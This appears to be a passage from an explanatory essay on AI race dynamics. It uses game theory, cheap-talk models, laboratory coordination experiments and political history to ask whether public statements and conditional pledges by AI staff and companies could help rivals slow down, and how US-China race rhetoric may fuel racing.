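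The best evidence that correcting a false belief about others can change behaviour comes from a very different setting. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of 30 from the same area. Answering anonymously, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters of the men underestimated how many in their own group had agreed, even though they earned money for guessing correctly.

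The researchers then told a random half of the men the true number. At the end, each man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who hadn't heard the number, 23% chose the service, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among those who had. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated support. Three to five months later, the wives of men who had heard the number were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home (16% compared with 6%) and to have had an interview (6% compared with 1%). The study was too small to detect a change in how many wives had jobs.

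The Saudi men who rarely discussed the subject misjudged other men's opinions most, so people seem to misjudge opinions more when they don't talk about them. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University, found largely the same underestimate of support. But it found different patterns for related questions about the effect on families, so people don't underestimate support for every opinion that looks unpopular.

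The Saudi men had less of a coordination problem than AI developers do. A man could help his wife find work without waiting for his neighbours to do the same, so learning their opinions was enough for him to act. An engineer who learns that most colleagues want to slow down may feel freer to speak, but still can't slow the industry alone.

Schulman signed *Pacing the Frontier* to help establish common knowledge that developers may need ways to coordinate. Signing doesn't commit him or anyone else to stop. In the same comment, he said he hoped companies would start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government became involved.

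Staff can learn from the list of names that colleagues and people at rival companies share their concern, which they can't learn from a chief executive's speech. Signing openly should have been fairly safe, since Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI had signed too. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories (24%) were anonymous in a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from 28 July. Some may value privacy, but the number is consistent with Kuran's idea that people hold back their views when speaking seems risky.

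A petition is a less accurate guide to opinion than the Saudi survey. It counts only the people who signed, and those who didn't may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never seen it. About 98% of the signatories on 28 July worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta, so those companies could learn almost nothing from the list about staff in China. An anonymous survey of every employee at each company, with the results published, would do more to correct false beliefs about what others think.

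### A pledge that waits for others

Someone who wants to slow down may still be unwilling to go first. A conditional pledge addresses this by taking effect only when enough people have signed. In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal on the online forum LessWrong, applied the idea to AI staff. Signers would agree to stop advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier company signed the pledge. The proposal did not set K or N. Its initial list of companies was OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

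Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would check where they worked and keep their names secret until enough people had signed. Until then, it would publish how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies. The public could then see how many researchers were prepared to act, even if the pledge never took effect.

The payoffs used earlier show why two racing developers might each sign a pledge that binds both if both sign and neither if only one does. In the stag hunt, each developer's payoff rises from −4 to 0 if both sign, and a developer that signs alone loses nothing. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, where an ordinary offer achieves little, signing can raise a developer's payoff from −1 to 0. But the pledge has to be enforced there, because each developer would still gain by breaking it.

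The pledge is harder for individual researchers to carry out. They could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face penalties beyond losing their jobs. The proposal offers no way to verify someone's employer without a risk that the employer finds out. Publishing the totals could also backfire, because a low number would make it common knowledge that few people were willing to stop.

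It is also unclear how much a walkout would slow AI down. A commenter on the proposal argued that progress may depend more on resources such as computing power than on researchers. The proposer replied that companies still needed their researchers, but that the time when a walkout could have a major effect might be ending. No researcher had yet committed to the pledge, and the proposer was still looking for feedback and someone else to organise it.

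### Did the leaders already know?

The heads of AI companies had much less to learn from the July statement than their staff did. Hassabis and Amodei had publicly discussed a pause at Davos in January. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, wrote in her comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that "many prominent leaders in AI have publicly supported the ability to slow down". Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording.

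One reply is that coordination also depends on people who were not part of those conversations. Staff can pressure their employers, or even refuse to work, but only if they know others would join them. A government official considering limits on AI has to guess whether the industry's experts would object, and a signed public statement makes that easier to judge. Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down with White House officials, but legislators and voters learn nothing from a private conversation, and they can't press for a law if they don't know the companies might accept it. This reply is plausible, but it would be stronger with a survey, like the Saudi one, of what staff and officials believed about others' views before July.

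The reply also doesn't explain the companies' conduct. If their leaders had lacked only common knowledge of one another's concern, the exchange at Davos should have provided much of it, yet in July their own employees were still describing a race. A chief executive can be certain that a rival is worried about racing and still think there is more than a 25% chance that the rival will race.

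## Can words that cost nothing persuade rivals to hold back?

A conditional racer that doubts its rival needs a reason to trust it, and the easiest one for the rival to offer is a promise to hold back. But a developer gives up nothing by making that promise and can still race afterward. Economists have worked out when such a promise should change a sensible listener's mind, and they have tested their answers on hundreds of students.

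### Rough warnings and exact ones

The theory dates from 1982, when the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled a speaker who knows something a listener needs to know. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain it with the example of a job applicant who knows her own ability. If only able applicants would enjoy a demanding job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability, the employer can learn nothing from her claims. If she wants to exaggerate only a little, the employer can still learn something, provided she speaks vaguely.

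Warnings about AI can work the same way. Suppose a lab knows how dangerous it is to hurry, on a scale from 0 to 100. Its rival starts out thinking every level is equally likely, and will slow down by one point for each point of danger it expects. The lab wants the rival to slow down by 10 points more than the actual danger level. If the rival believed exact figures, the lab would add 10 to the true one. The rival would learn to subtract 10, and the lab would then add 20.

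But the lab can honestly say whether the danger is above or below 30. A rival that hears "below" slows down by 15, the middle of the range from 0 to 30, and a rival that hears "above" slows down by 65. If the true danger is 20, the lab wants the rival to slow down by 30. Since 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, the lab truthfully says "below." If the lab wanted 25 extra points of slowdown instead of 10, the rival could learn nothing from what the lab says.

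In the earlier payoff table, a developer always gains when its rival holds back, so it wants the rival to think the danger is as great as possible. A competitor's diagnosis of the AI race is therefore weak evidence, unless exaggerating would also hurt that competitor, for example by leading a government to restrict both developers.

### Two tests of a promise

An offer is about what the speaker will do, and the speaker can still change its mind. Farrell and Rabin suggest that a listener ask two questions about it:

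1. If the speaker thought the listener believed the promise, would it want to keep it? They call such a promise self-committing.
2. Does the speaker want the listener to believe the promise only if it is true? They call such a promise self-signalling.

If a friend who wants to have dinner with you names a restaurant, the message passes both tests, because your friend will want to go there if you believe it and has no reason to mislead you. In a prisoner's dilemma, "I will hold back" fails both, because a developer does better by racing than by keeping the promise, and a developer that plans to race gains if its rival believes the lie.

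In a stag hunt, the promise passes the first test, since a developer whose rival trusts it gets 0 by keeping its word and −2 by racing. The second test is the problem, as the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). In his example, two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if both play safe. If only one plays safe, that player gets 8 and the other gets nothing. A player who plans to play safe can therefore gain by persuading the other to cooperate, which raises the first player's payoff from 7 to 8. Since both players would promise to cooperate whatever they planned, Aumann concluded that an agreement to do so "conveys no information about what the players will do".

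His objection applies to the payoff table for AI developers. A developer that races gets m more if its rival holds back, so a successful lie is worth m. With the stag hunt's numbers, the liar loses 2 instead of 4. The objection would disappear only if m were zero, meaning a developer gained nothing by racing alone.

Farrell and Rabin accept Aumann's logic but still suspect that talk would help a good deal. Farrell argued in 1988 that it matters whether a player speaks before or after deciding what to do. A player who has already decided to race will lie about it. But a player who speaks before deciding may reason that the listener probably believed the promise to hold back, which makes keeping it the best choice.

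Farrell and Rabin see the same pattern in business. When one firm tells its only competitor, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine", the proposal passes the first test and usually fails the second. Antitrust law still discourages competitors from discussing prices, and Farrell and Rabin think experiments generally support that caution.

### How 1% of developers can make everyone race

Aumann's players at least know each other's payoffs. AI developers don't, and even a little doubt about a rival's payoffs can make coordination much harder. In the earlier example of spreading fear, one developer in four was a committed racer. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that a tiny share can be enough to make that fear spread.

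Suppose m is 2, d is 10, and a rival's cost of racing is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1.9 and 9.5. Only developers with a cost below 2 are committed racers, and they make up 0.1 / 7.6, or about 1.3%. As before, p is the chance that the rival races. The earlier condition for racing can be rearranged as

c < m + (d − m)p, which is here c < 2 + 8p.

With p at 1.3%, developers with a cost below 2.11 race too. That increases the share of racers to 2.7%, which raises the cutoff to 2.22. Each further round of reasoning multiplies the cutoff by 8 / 7.6, or about 1.053.

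| Rounds of reasoning | A developer races if its cost is below | Share of developers racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 2.11 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 3.34 | 19% |
| 20 | 5.58 | 48% |
| 30 | 9.32 | 98% |
| 31 | 9.81 | 100% |

After 31 rounds, the cutoff is above every developer's cost, so everyone races. Nobody has changed their opinion of the technology, and everyone still thinks nearly 99% of developers would prefer mutual restraint.

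The fear keeps spreading only if enough developers have costs just above each new cutoff. If nearly all of them had costs close to 8, it would stop. Each side must also be uncertain about the other's cost, since Baliga and Sjöström show that the fear can't spread if one player's cost is common knowledge. And few people reason through 31 steps, so fear would probably take over less completely among real rivals than it does in the model.

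### An exchange that can stop the spread

Developers can't be relied on to say honestly which kind they are. Suppose that those with low costs of racing are meant to say "Hawk" and those with high costs "Dove". Saying "Hawk" would warn a rival to race, so the keenest racers would rather say "Dove". Baliga and Sjöström prove that whenever players divide at a single cutoff in this way, everyone ends up racing.

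They found a less obvious arrangement that works. It has two cutoffs, and the developers at both extremes say the same thing. Solving their equations for the example above gives these groups:

| Group | Cost of racing | Share | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 2.07 | 2% | Dove |
| Fairly tough | 2.07 to 5.72 | 48% | Hawk |
| Normal | Above 5.72 | 50% | Dove |

If both developers say "Hawk", both then hold back, since each has revealed that it is not a committed racer. If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both race. If both say "Dove", normal developers hold back and very tough ones race.

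Two normal developers can trust each other because the fairly tough ones have identified themselves. Fear spread through the developers just above each cutoff, and most of them are no longer among the Doves. After two "Dove" messages, a developer puts the chance that its rival will race at about 4%, and every normal developer would hold back even if that chance were about 40%.

No group gains by switching messages:

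- A committed racer with a cost of 1.95 wants its rival to hold back, which happens slightly more often after "Dove" (50%) than after "Hawk" (48%). It averages −0.96 by saying "Dove" and −0.99 by saying "Hawk".
- A fairly tough developer with a cost of 4 mainly wants to avoid being the only one to hold back. "Hawk" lets it know exactly what its rival will do, and it averages −2.08. If it says "Dove" and trusts other Doves, it averages −2.14.
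- A normal developer with a cost of 8 mainly wants to avoid racing. It averages −4.07 by saying "Dove" and −4.16 by saying "Hawk", because "Hawk" gets it into more races.

Words alone can therefore carry information, even though every developer, whatever its plans, wants its rival to hold back. Baliga told Kellogg Insight in *A Strategy for Peace* (2012) that rivals have "huge incentives to bluff", but that "enough communication can occur to get out of it".

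"Hawk" is informative because saying it has a drawback for the speaker. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) finds a similar logic in diplomacy. In 1876 Russia asked how Germany would respond to a Russian war against Austria-Hungary, and Germany replied privately that it could not guarantee its neutrality. The reply was only words, but Russia believed it because a Germany with little interest in Austria would not have risked antagonizing Russia. An offer to hold back has no such drawback, because a rival who believes it does what a liar would want.

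### Where the exchange fails

In the example, both developers hold back only 48% of the time. That is much better than never, but far short of the paper's main result, that talk can reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero. That result holds when m is small enough. A small m also makes committed racers rare, but their rarity alone isn't enough to produce the result. If m stays at 2 and the lowest possible cost rises towards 2, committed racers almost disappear, yet both developers still hold back only about half the time.

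The next table shows how small m has to be. Again, d is 10, and without talk everyone would race in all three cases.

| m | Range of costs | Committed racers | Both hold back after talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 to 9.5 | 1.3% | 48% |
| 0.01 | 0 to 9.5 | 0.1% | 77% |
| 0.001 | 0 to 9.5 | 0.01% | 91% |

To get above 90%, the gain from racing alone has to be about a ten-thousandth of the damage from falling behind. AI companies compete for customers and investment, so that gain is surely much larger for them. Baliga and Sjöström say in *The Hobbesian Trap* that nothing can persuade a conditional racer to trust a rival that is likely to be a committed racer.

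Talk also leaves honest developers open to exploitation. In about 2% of pairs in the first example, a very tough developer says "Dove" and then races against a normal one that trusted it. Baliga and Sjöström show that any exchange that sometimes prevents a race must also sometimes let a committed racer take advantage. Their historical example is Hitler, who signed an accord in 1935 limiting the German fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's without intending to respect it.

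Even when good communication is possible, rivals may not achieve it. The equations in the first example have a second solution, a pair of cutoffs with which both developers hold back only 17% of the time. There is also always an equilibrium in which everyone ignores what everyone says, which economists call babbling.

The model also uses language strangely. Farrell and Rabin argue that people start from the ordinary meaning of words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie. Two executives who had just heard each other vow to win would probably not conclude that it was safe to slow down. The model is better as a proof that cheap talk can work than as a guide to what AI companies should say. It also has only two players, who speak once and act once, and messages from hawkish outsiders can change the result.

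### Stag hunts in the laboratory

Experiments can show whether people trust promises that fail the second test. In an early experiment, described in *Communication in coordination games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross had pairs play a stag hunt. The safe choice paid 800 points whatever the partner did, and the risky choice paid 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. A player who chose the safe option gained nothing by deceiving the partner, so Aumann's objection did not apply.

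Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, compared that game with one in which players could gain by lying. They recruited 160 people at the University of Manchester, who each played ten rounds against ten different partners and earned about £8. In half the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose". Some sessions used the original payoffs. In others, the safe choice paid 900 if the partner took the risk and 700 if not, which raised m in the payoff table from 0 to 200.

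Players promised to take the risk about equally often in both games, but they kept their promises far more often when lying brought no gain. In that game, when both players in a pair promised to take the risk, both did so 137 out of 148 times (93%), compared with 32 out of 130 (25%) in the game where lying brought a gain. The two games had produced similar results without messages, so the change in payoffs seems to have specifically made promises less reliable.

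Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. His 162 participants in Barcelona also played games that rewarded lying, but only one player in each pair sent a message. Senders promised to take the risk 95% of the time. After such a promise, both the senders and the receivers took the risk 94% of the time.

| Experiment | Did lying pay? | Who sent messages | Both took the risk, without messages | Both took the risk, with messages |
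|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Communication in coordination games* | No | One player | 0% | 53% |
| *Communication in coordination games* | No | Both | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | No | Both | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | Yes | Both | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness | Yes | One player | 19% | 86% |

The danger of trusting a partner doesn't explain the difference between the last two rows. In one of Charness's three versions, a player should take the risk only if the partner is at least 87.5% likely to do the same, the same figure as in the Manchester game. Lying was worth less in Barcelona, at 10 points when cooperation paid 90, than in Manchester, at 200 points when cooperation paid 1,000. The number of speakers may matter too. Agranov's survey of this research, *Communication in Games*, found that in stag hunts with equal payoffs, messages from one player are highly effective, while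 messages from both have less consistent effects.

Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing. In some sessions, everyone knew that the sender had chosen an action before writing the message. When the sender promised to take the risk in these sessions, both players took it only 46% of the time, and the overall results were not statistically distinguishable from those without messages. An AI company that offers to hold back after paying for its next training run is in much the same position, because its rivals have good reason to think it made its decision before making the offer.

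People may not make a promise even when it would be believed. Clark and colleagues ran a third game in which a player who chose the safe option wanted the partner to choose it too, so nobody had a reason to lie. Only about half the messages proposed the risky option, and pairs mostly settled on the safe one, which paid each player 900 instead of the 1,000 they would have earned if both had chosen the risky one. Developers who think racing together is nearly as good as holding back together might likewise not bother offering to hold back.

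### When racing always pays

If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back fails both tests and should have no effect. One of Charness's sessions supports this. Senders promised to cooperate 80% of the time, but 90% of all choices were to defect, the equivalent of racing.

Most experiments are more encouraging. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates from games in which each person gains by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate. On average, communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations, a large effect. *Institutions and cooperation*, a later meta-analysis of six decades of research, compared nine features of such games and found that communication and sanctions (rewards and punishments) increased cooperation the most.

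Communication raises cooperation much more when it is face to face than when it is written, which may be why Charness's written promises failed. In Balliet's analysis, the effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, found that talking face to face raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attributed about 74% of the increase to players working out how cooperative their partner was and acting accordingly. A published statement gives a rival much less evidence of willingness to cooperate than a conversation does, especially if a communications team has polished the statement.

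Players' actual preferences may also differ from the stated payoffs. Farrell and Rabin suggest that many players in a prisoner's dilemma with moderate stakes get some satisfaction from cooperating with a cooperative partner. For them the game is a stag hunt, and a promise can help them cooperate.

Repeated play has a similar effect. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played prisoner's dilemmas in which each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. Each player earned 30 points a round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected, while defecting against a cooperator earned 37. Against a partner who cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects, constant cooperation earns 150 points on average and constant defection earns 105. Keeping a promise can therefore earn more than breaking it, as it can for the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's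 model that watch and respond to each other.

Most participants played against an AI system, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and knew it. Without conversation, they cooperated in 49% of rounds. One chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it only to 85%. Among participants who chatted before every round, those playing another person cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those playing the AI, although the gap was borderline statistically significant and shrank in later games.

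One conversation was probably enough because the AI was such a reliable partner. It opened by cooperating in at least nine games out of ten, with or without a chat, and rarely defected first. The experiment shows that talk can persuade people to trust a trustworthy partner, but we can learn little from it about a partner that makes promises and then races.

Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when a partner defected, they carried out only about half of their threats to punish. An offer to hold back if others do implies a threat to race if they don't, and a rival might doubt the threat more than the promise.

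### Pledges to stay below a threshold

Danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something more like a stag hunt if everyone knows where the danger starts. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in a 2012 experiment on climate negotiations. Groups of ten players had to contribute enough to avoid a disaster that would cost every member money. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

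When players knew exactly how much they needed to contribute, groups nearly always avoided the disaster. Each player could see that falling short would cause it, so keeping a pledge was worthwhile as long as the others kept theirs. When players knew only a range for the amount needed, they still agreed on targets, but cooperation collapsed. Contributing slightly less raised the risk only slightly, so each player was tempted to save money. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be damaged cooperation much less.

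AI developers are in the less favourable position because nobody knows at what capability AI becomes too dangerous to develop at full speed, or how quickly safety research moves that point. Even if AI leaders agree that disaster is possible, as many do, they may make sincere-sounding pledges that each company then falls slightly short of. An agreed limit that everyone can recognise, even a somewhat arbitrary one, could make pledges easier to keep, but only if crossing it brought a definite penalty. A government would have to impose that penalty for an arbitrary limit, whereas nature imposed it in the experiment.

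### From students to AI companies

These experiments are most relevant to AI when a few players deal with each other repeatedly. Companies have some advantages over the students. Most of the students were anonymous and played each partner once, while chief executives know one another and can respond to a broken promise for years.

But the stag hunt experiments left out the main problem in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Both players saw the same payoffs, so each knew that the other would earn most if both took the risk. An AI developer can't be sure of that about its rival. Agranov notes that researchers know much less about communication when players have private information. In one encouraging study from her survey, players had private information about how much they preferred one of two ways of coordinating. Free conversation raised coordination to 85%, although players tended to exaggerate.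 But those players all wanted to match their partner's choice, and none had a reason to lie like a committed racer's.

AI companies' interests are also less equal than those of most pairs of students. In Agranov's experiments, talk worked well in a stag hunt when both players gained equally from the better outcome, but had little effect when only one of them gained. A joint slowdown could easily benefit some companies more than others, either by protecting the leader's advantage or by giving the rest time to catch up.

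The AI race may be more like chicken, where each player wants the other to give way, than a stag hunt. Agranov reports that in chicken, a message from one player raised successful coordination only from 48% to 53%. In a related game, three players each hoped that someone else would volunteer for a costly task. When one of them could speak first, that player usually announced that it would not volunteer, and one of the others did the work. If each AI company would rather a rival slowed down, the first to speak may likewise announce that it will not slow down.

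The stakes are also much higher in an AI race than in these experiments. Charness varied how much a player lost by trusting the wrong partner and found almost no effect on behaviour, but his participants earned only about $10 per session. A company that slows down alone could lose its best customers and staff. Its chief executive may also have to persuade a board and investors who never promised to slow down, while a student in an experiment can keep a promise without anyone else's agreement.

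## When does talk of a race make rivals race harder?

In those experiments, the same people spoke and acted. But much of the talk about an AI race comes from legislators, investors and defence contractors, who want one side to go faster but don't set either side's speed. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) models what such a person can achieve with words alone.

### How one hawk can make both sides race

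In the model, two countries, A and B, each choose between racing and holding back. The payoffs are those in the earlier table for AI developers, and each country knows its own cost of racing but not the other's. A third player, a hawk from A, also knows A's cost. The hawk always wants A to race and B to hold back, and both countries know this. Before they choose, the hawk makes one public statement, at no cost.

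It might seem that they would ignore such a biased speaker. But when d is larger than m, as in a stag hunt, one side's racing makes the other keener to race, and the hawk's words can change what both sides do. Suppose m is 2, d is 10, and each country's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 16. If nobody spoke, each country would race when its cost was below 4, which is a 25% chance. With a hawk in country A, the model gives this result:

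1. If A's cost is below 4.3 or above 7, A will do the same thing whatever the hawk says. A provocation would only make B more likely to race, so the hawk avoids one.
2. If A's cost is between 4.3 and 7, A will hold back if things stay calm but race if it is frightened enough of B. The hawk makes a provocative statement.
3. B knows when the hawk chooses to provoke, so it takes the statement as a sign that A is about to race. B then races unless its own cost is above 10, so there is a 62.5% chance that it races.
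4. Against that chance, A does better by racing whenever its cost is below 2 + 8 × 0.625, or 7. So A races, as B expected.

Without the hawk, A would have held back in every case where the hawk provokes. B also races more often when the hawk stays silent, 29% of the time instead of 25%, because B learns from the silence that A is not one of the waverers, who would have held back if there were no hawk.

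| | Both race | Only one races | Both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hawk | 6% | 38% | 56% |
| A hawk in country A | 18% | 42% | 40% |
| A hawk in each country | 22% | 43% | 35% |

With these numbers, adding a second hawk makes matters slightly worse. In other cases it could make peace more likely, because B's hawk reveals something about B. A single hawk leaves both countries worse off, whatever their costs. Even a committed racer in country A, who agrees with the hawk, is worse off because the rival races more often.

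A known pacifist has no such power in this game. The pacifist would call for restraint whatever A was planning, so B learns nothing about A from the call. The same is true of a campaigner who would demand an AI slowdown under any circumstances.

The two countries could agree to ignore the hawk, but Aumann's objection applies to that agreement too. A leader who ignores a provocation may also look weak. Baliga and Sjöström show that if leaders gain enough popularity by responding aggressively, ignoring the hawk is no longer an equilibrium.

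### When racing makes the other side back down

In a game like chicken, the hawk's words have no effect. A statement that made B more likely to race would make A back down, which the hawk doesn't want. The hawk would therefore always choose whichever words made B least aggressive, and B would learn nothing from them. A pacifist can influence this game, but in the model, a "peace rally" in country A makes B more aggressive by revealing that A will give way.

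The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a similar distinction in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In his spiral model, each side arms because it fears the other, so threats make matters worse and reassurance helps. In his deterrence model, an aggressive state is testing how much it can get away with, so reassurance looks like weakness and threats work. Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the spiral with the fear before the First World War, and the danger of too little deterrence with Hitler, whom it emboldened.

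The two models imply opposite policies, and governments often can't tell which one applies. During the Cold War, people disagreed about whether toughness would make the Soviet Union back down or become more aggressive. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a provocation still works when the chance that the rival is the kind that backs down is small, but not when it is large.

Which model fits AI depends partly on how bad each side thinks coming second would be, and people who vow to win often say it would be a disaster. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President JD Vance's warning that if the United States paused, Americans could find themselves "all enslaved" to AI mediated by the People's Republic of China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that President Trump proclaimed in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chinese leaders who believed this would have more reason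 to race, so a vow in these terms is a poor way to persuade them to accept second place.

### When a false claim comes true

The sociologist Robert Merton described the general pattern in 1948. He called it a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is failing and rush to withdraw their money, which makes it fail.

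A false claim that a rival is racing can have the same effect. A conditional racer that believes the claim speeds up, and the rival notices and speeds up too, which makes the claim true. Arbel and Tokson argue that this could happen between the United States and China. Each country's investment looks aggressive to the other, and each round of spending seems to prove that the race is real. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports the same warning from the contributors to a collection of essays published at Cambridge in 2026.

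Talk of a race causes racing only among conditional racers, who race if they expect their rivals to. Committed racers would have raced anyway. In a game of chicken, such talk has the opposite effect, because a side that expects its rival to race will hold back. The theory is hard to test because an outsider looking back would see a warning followed by a race whether the warning caused the race or correctly predicted it.

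### One statement, several audiences

Speakers may provoke a foreign rival while trying to persuade people at home. *Collusion Among Adversaries* (Malis, 2025) models a leader who wants domestic support for a conflict with a rival. The supporters could be voters, a legislature or smaller allied states. They don't want a conflict and will back the leader only if they think one is coming anyway.

The leader first sends the rival a provocative or reassuring message, and sending either kind carries no direct penalty. The rival can't tell whether a provocation is a bluff. Since preparing early would reduce its losses in a conflict, a moderately hostile rival mobilises when provoked. The supporters see the mobilisation and back the leader, even though they suspect the leader caused it. Malis calls this collusion because each leader, by responding to the other, helps manipulate the people whose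 support is at stake.

One of his examples is the Ems Dispatch of 1870. Otto von Bismarck wanted the smaller German states to unite behind Prussia, and his provocative telegram helped lead France to declare war. Provocation can also fail. In 2024, according to Malis, South Korea's government tried to provoke North Korea by dropping propaganda leaflets from drones. Kim Jong Un did not mobilise, and South Koreans saw no external threat that would justify their president's declaration of martial law.

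A public message has either the same effect or a stronger one, because the supporters also take it as a sign that conflict is coming. But a leader can also use messages to reassure a rival, and in one version of the model, peace is more likely when the leader can send them.

Malis presented this work in progress in conference slides, and his cases involve wars or the threat of war. Still, the heads of AI companies also need support at home, such as government contracts, electricity and favourable rules. They can name a foreign rival to get it, even if the rival does nothing, as long as legislators accept the threat without evidence. The argument becomes more persuasive if the rival does act. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on the day Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said R1 showed that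 the race was "very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke the order.

When an American executive warns about China, the Chinese government can hear it too. It might dismiss the warning as a sales pitch or take it as evidence that the United States will never slow down. Other American companies can also hear the warning, and they may conclude that the executive doesn't intend to hold back in competing with them either.

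### How companies have used the race with China

The US–China race has been a common argument in Washington since 2017, when China announced its aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies and investors used it to ask for very different things:

| Speaker | Argument about the rivalry | Request |
|---|---|---|
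| Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI | China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI | A larger Pentagon budget for AI |
| A campaign site funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Safety testing rules would "let China take the lead on AI" | Rejection of a 2024 California bill |
| OpenAI | American AI must prevail over authoritarian Chinese AI | Faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules |
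| Amodei | China could overtake the United States if it built powerful AI first | Tighter controls on chip exports |
| Nvidia, which makes AI chips | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser controls on chip exports |

Amodei and Nvidia used the same rivalry to argue for opposite policies. A foreign government that heard the two countries were in a race would therefore learn little about what the United States was going to do.

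Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has used the argument for years. In 2018 he told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In August 2026 he still stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, found that industry representatives often invoked competition and hostility between countries. One executive instead warned senators not to adopt the kind of rules that China had.

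Officials have made the argument as readily as executives. Hegseth wrote in his January 2026 memorandum that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that AI doesn't reliably do what people intend. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the use of an arms race as a reason to regulate less "Regulation Sacrifice", and finds the argument in both the United States and China.

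Some of these speakers probably wanted to sell something and others were genuinely afraid, but it is hard to know how many believed what they said. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". But Axios reported in January 2025 that senior Biden officials also talked constantly about China in private, where they had less reason to perform for voters.

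### Is China racing?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), an early paper on this concern, considers the risks of describing AI as a race as well as those of an actual race. Those risks include an incentive to cut corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledge that the rhetoric partly reflects real changes in what companies and countries are doing, but they look for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

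Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 paper, *The most dangerous fiction*, concluding that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). In a later article, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he argued that China's AI strategy puts long-term development first.

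Chinese policy offers some support for this view. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy, according to Transformer. On AGI, the five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government also hasn't made a concerted attempt to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a state-led push for AGI would require.

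Some evidence points the other way. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI showed that this kind of reasoning model could work. They also cite Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Anthropic's models, which can help to train a competing model. Public documents also can't rule out a secret programme.

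The two sides also mean different things by "race". Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence counts against the claim that China's government is rushing to reach superintelligence first. But a country that only wants to keep up can still be in a harmful race.

His case also appears in several overlapping publications. The Transformer article draws heavily on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, another colleague and Transformer's editor. The article quotes a separate expert opinion from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who says the Chinese Communist Party has long valued AI as a way to advance its economic, political and social goals.

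### The case for vowing to win

Someone who thinks the rivalry is real can reply that keeping quiet wouldn't end it, because companies would still compete for customers and governments would still watch each other's military programmes. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, silence isn't reassuring either once everyone knows there is a hawk.

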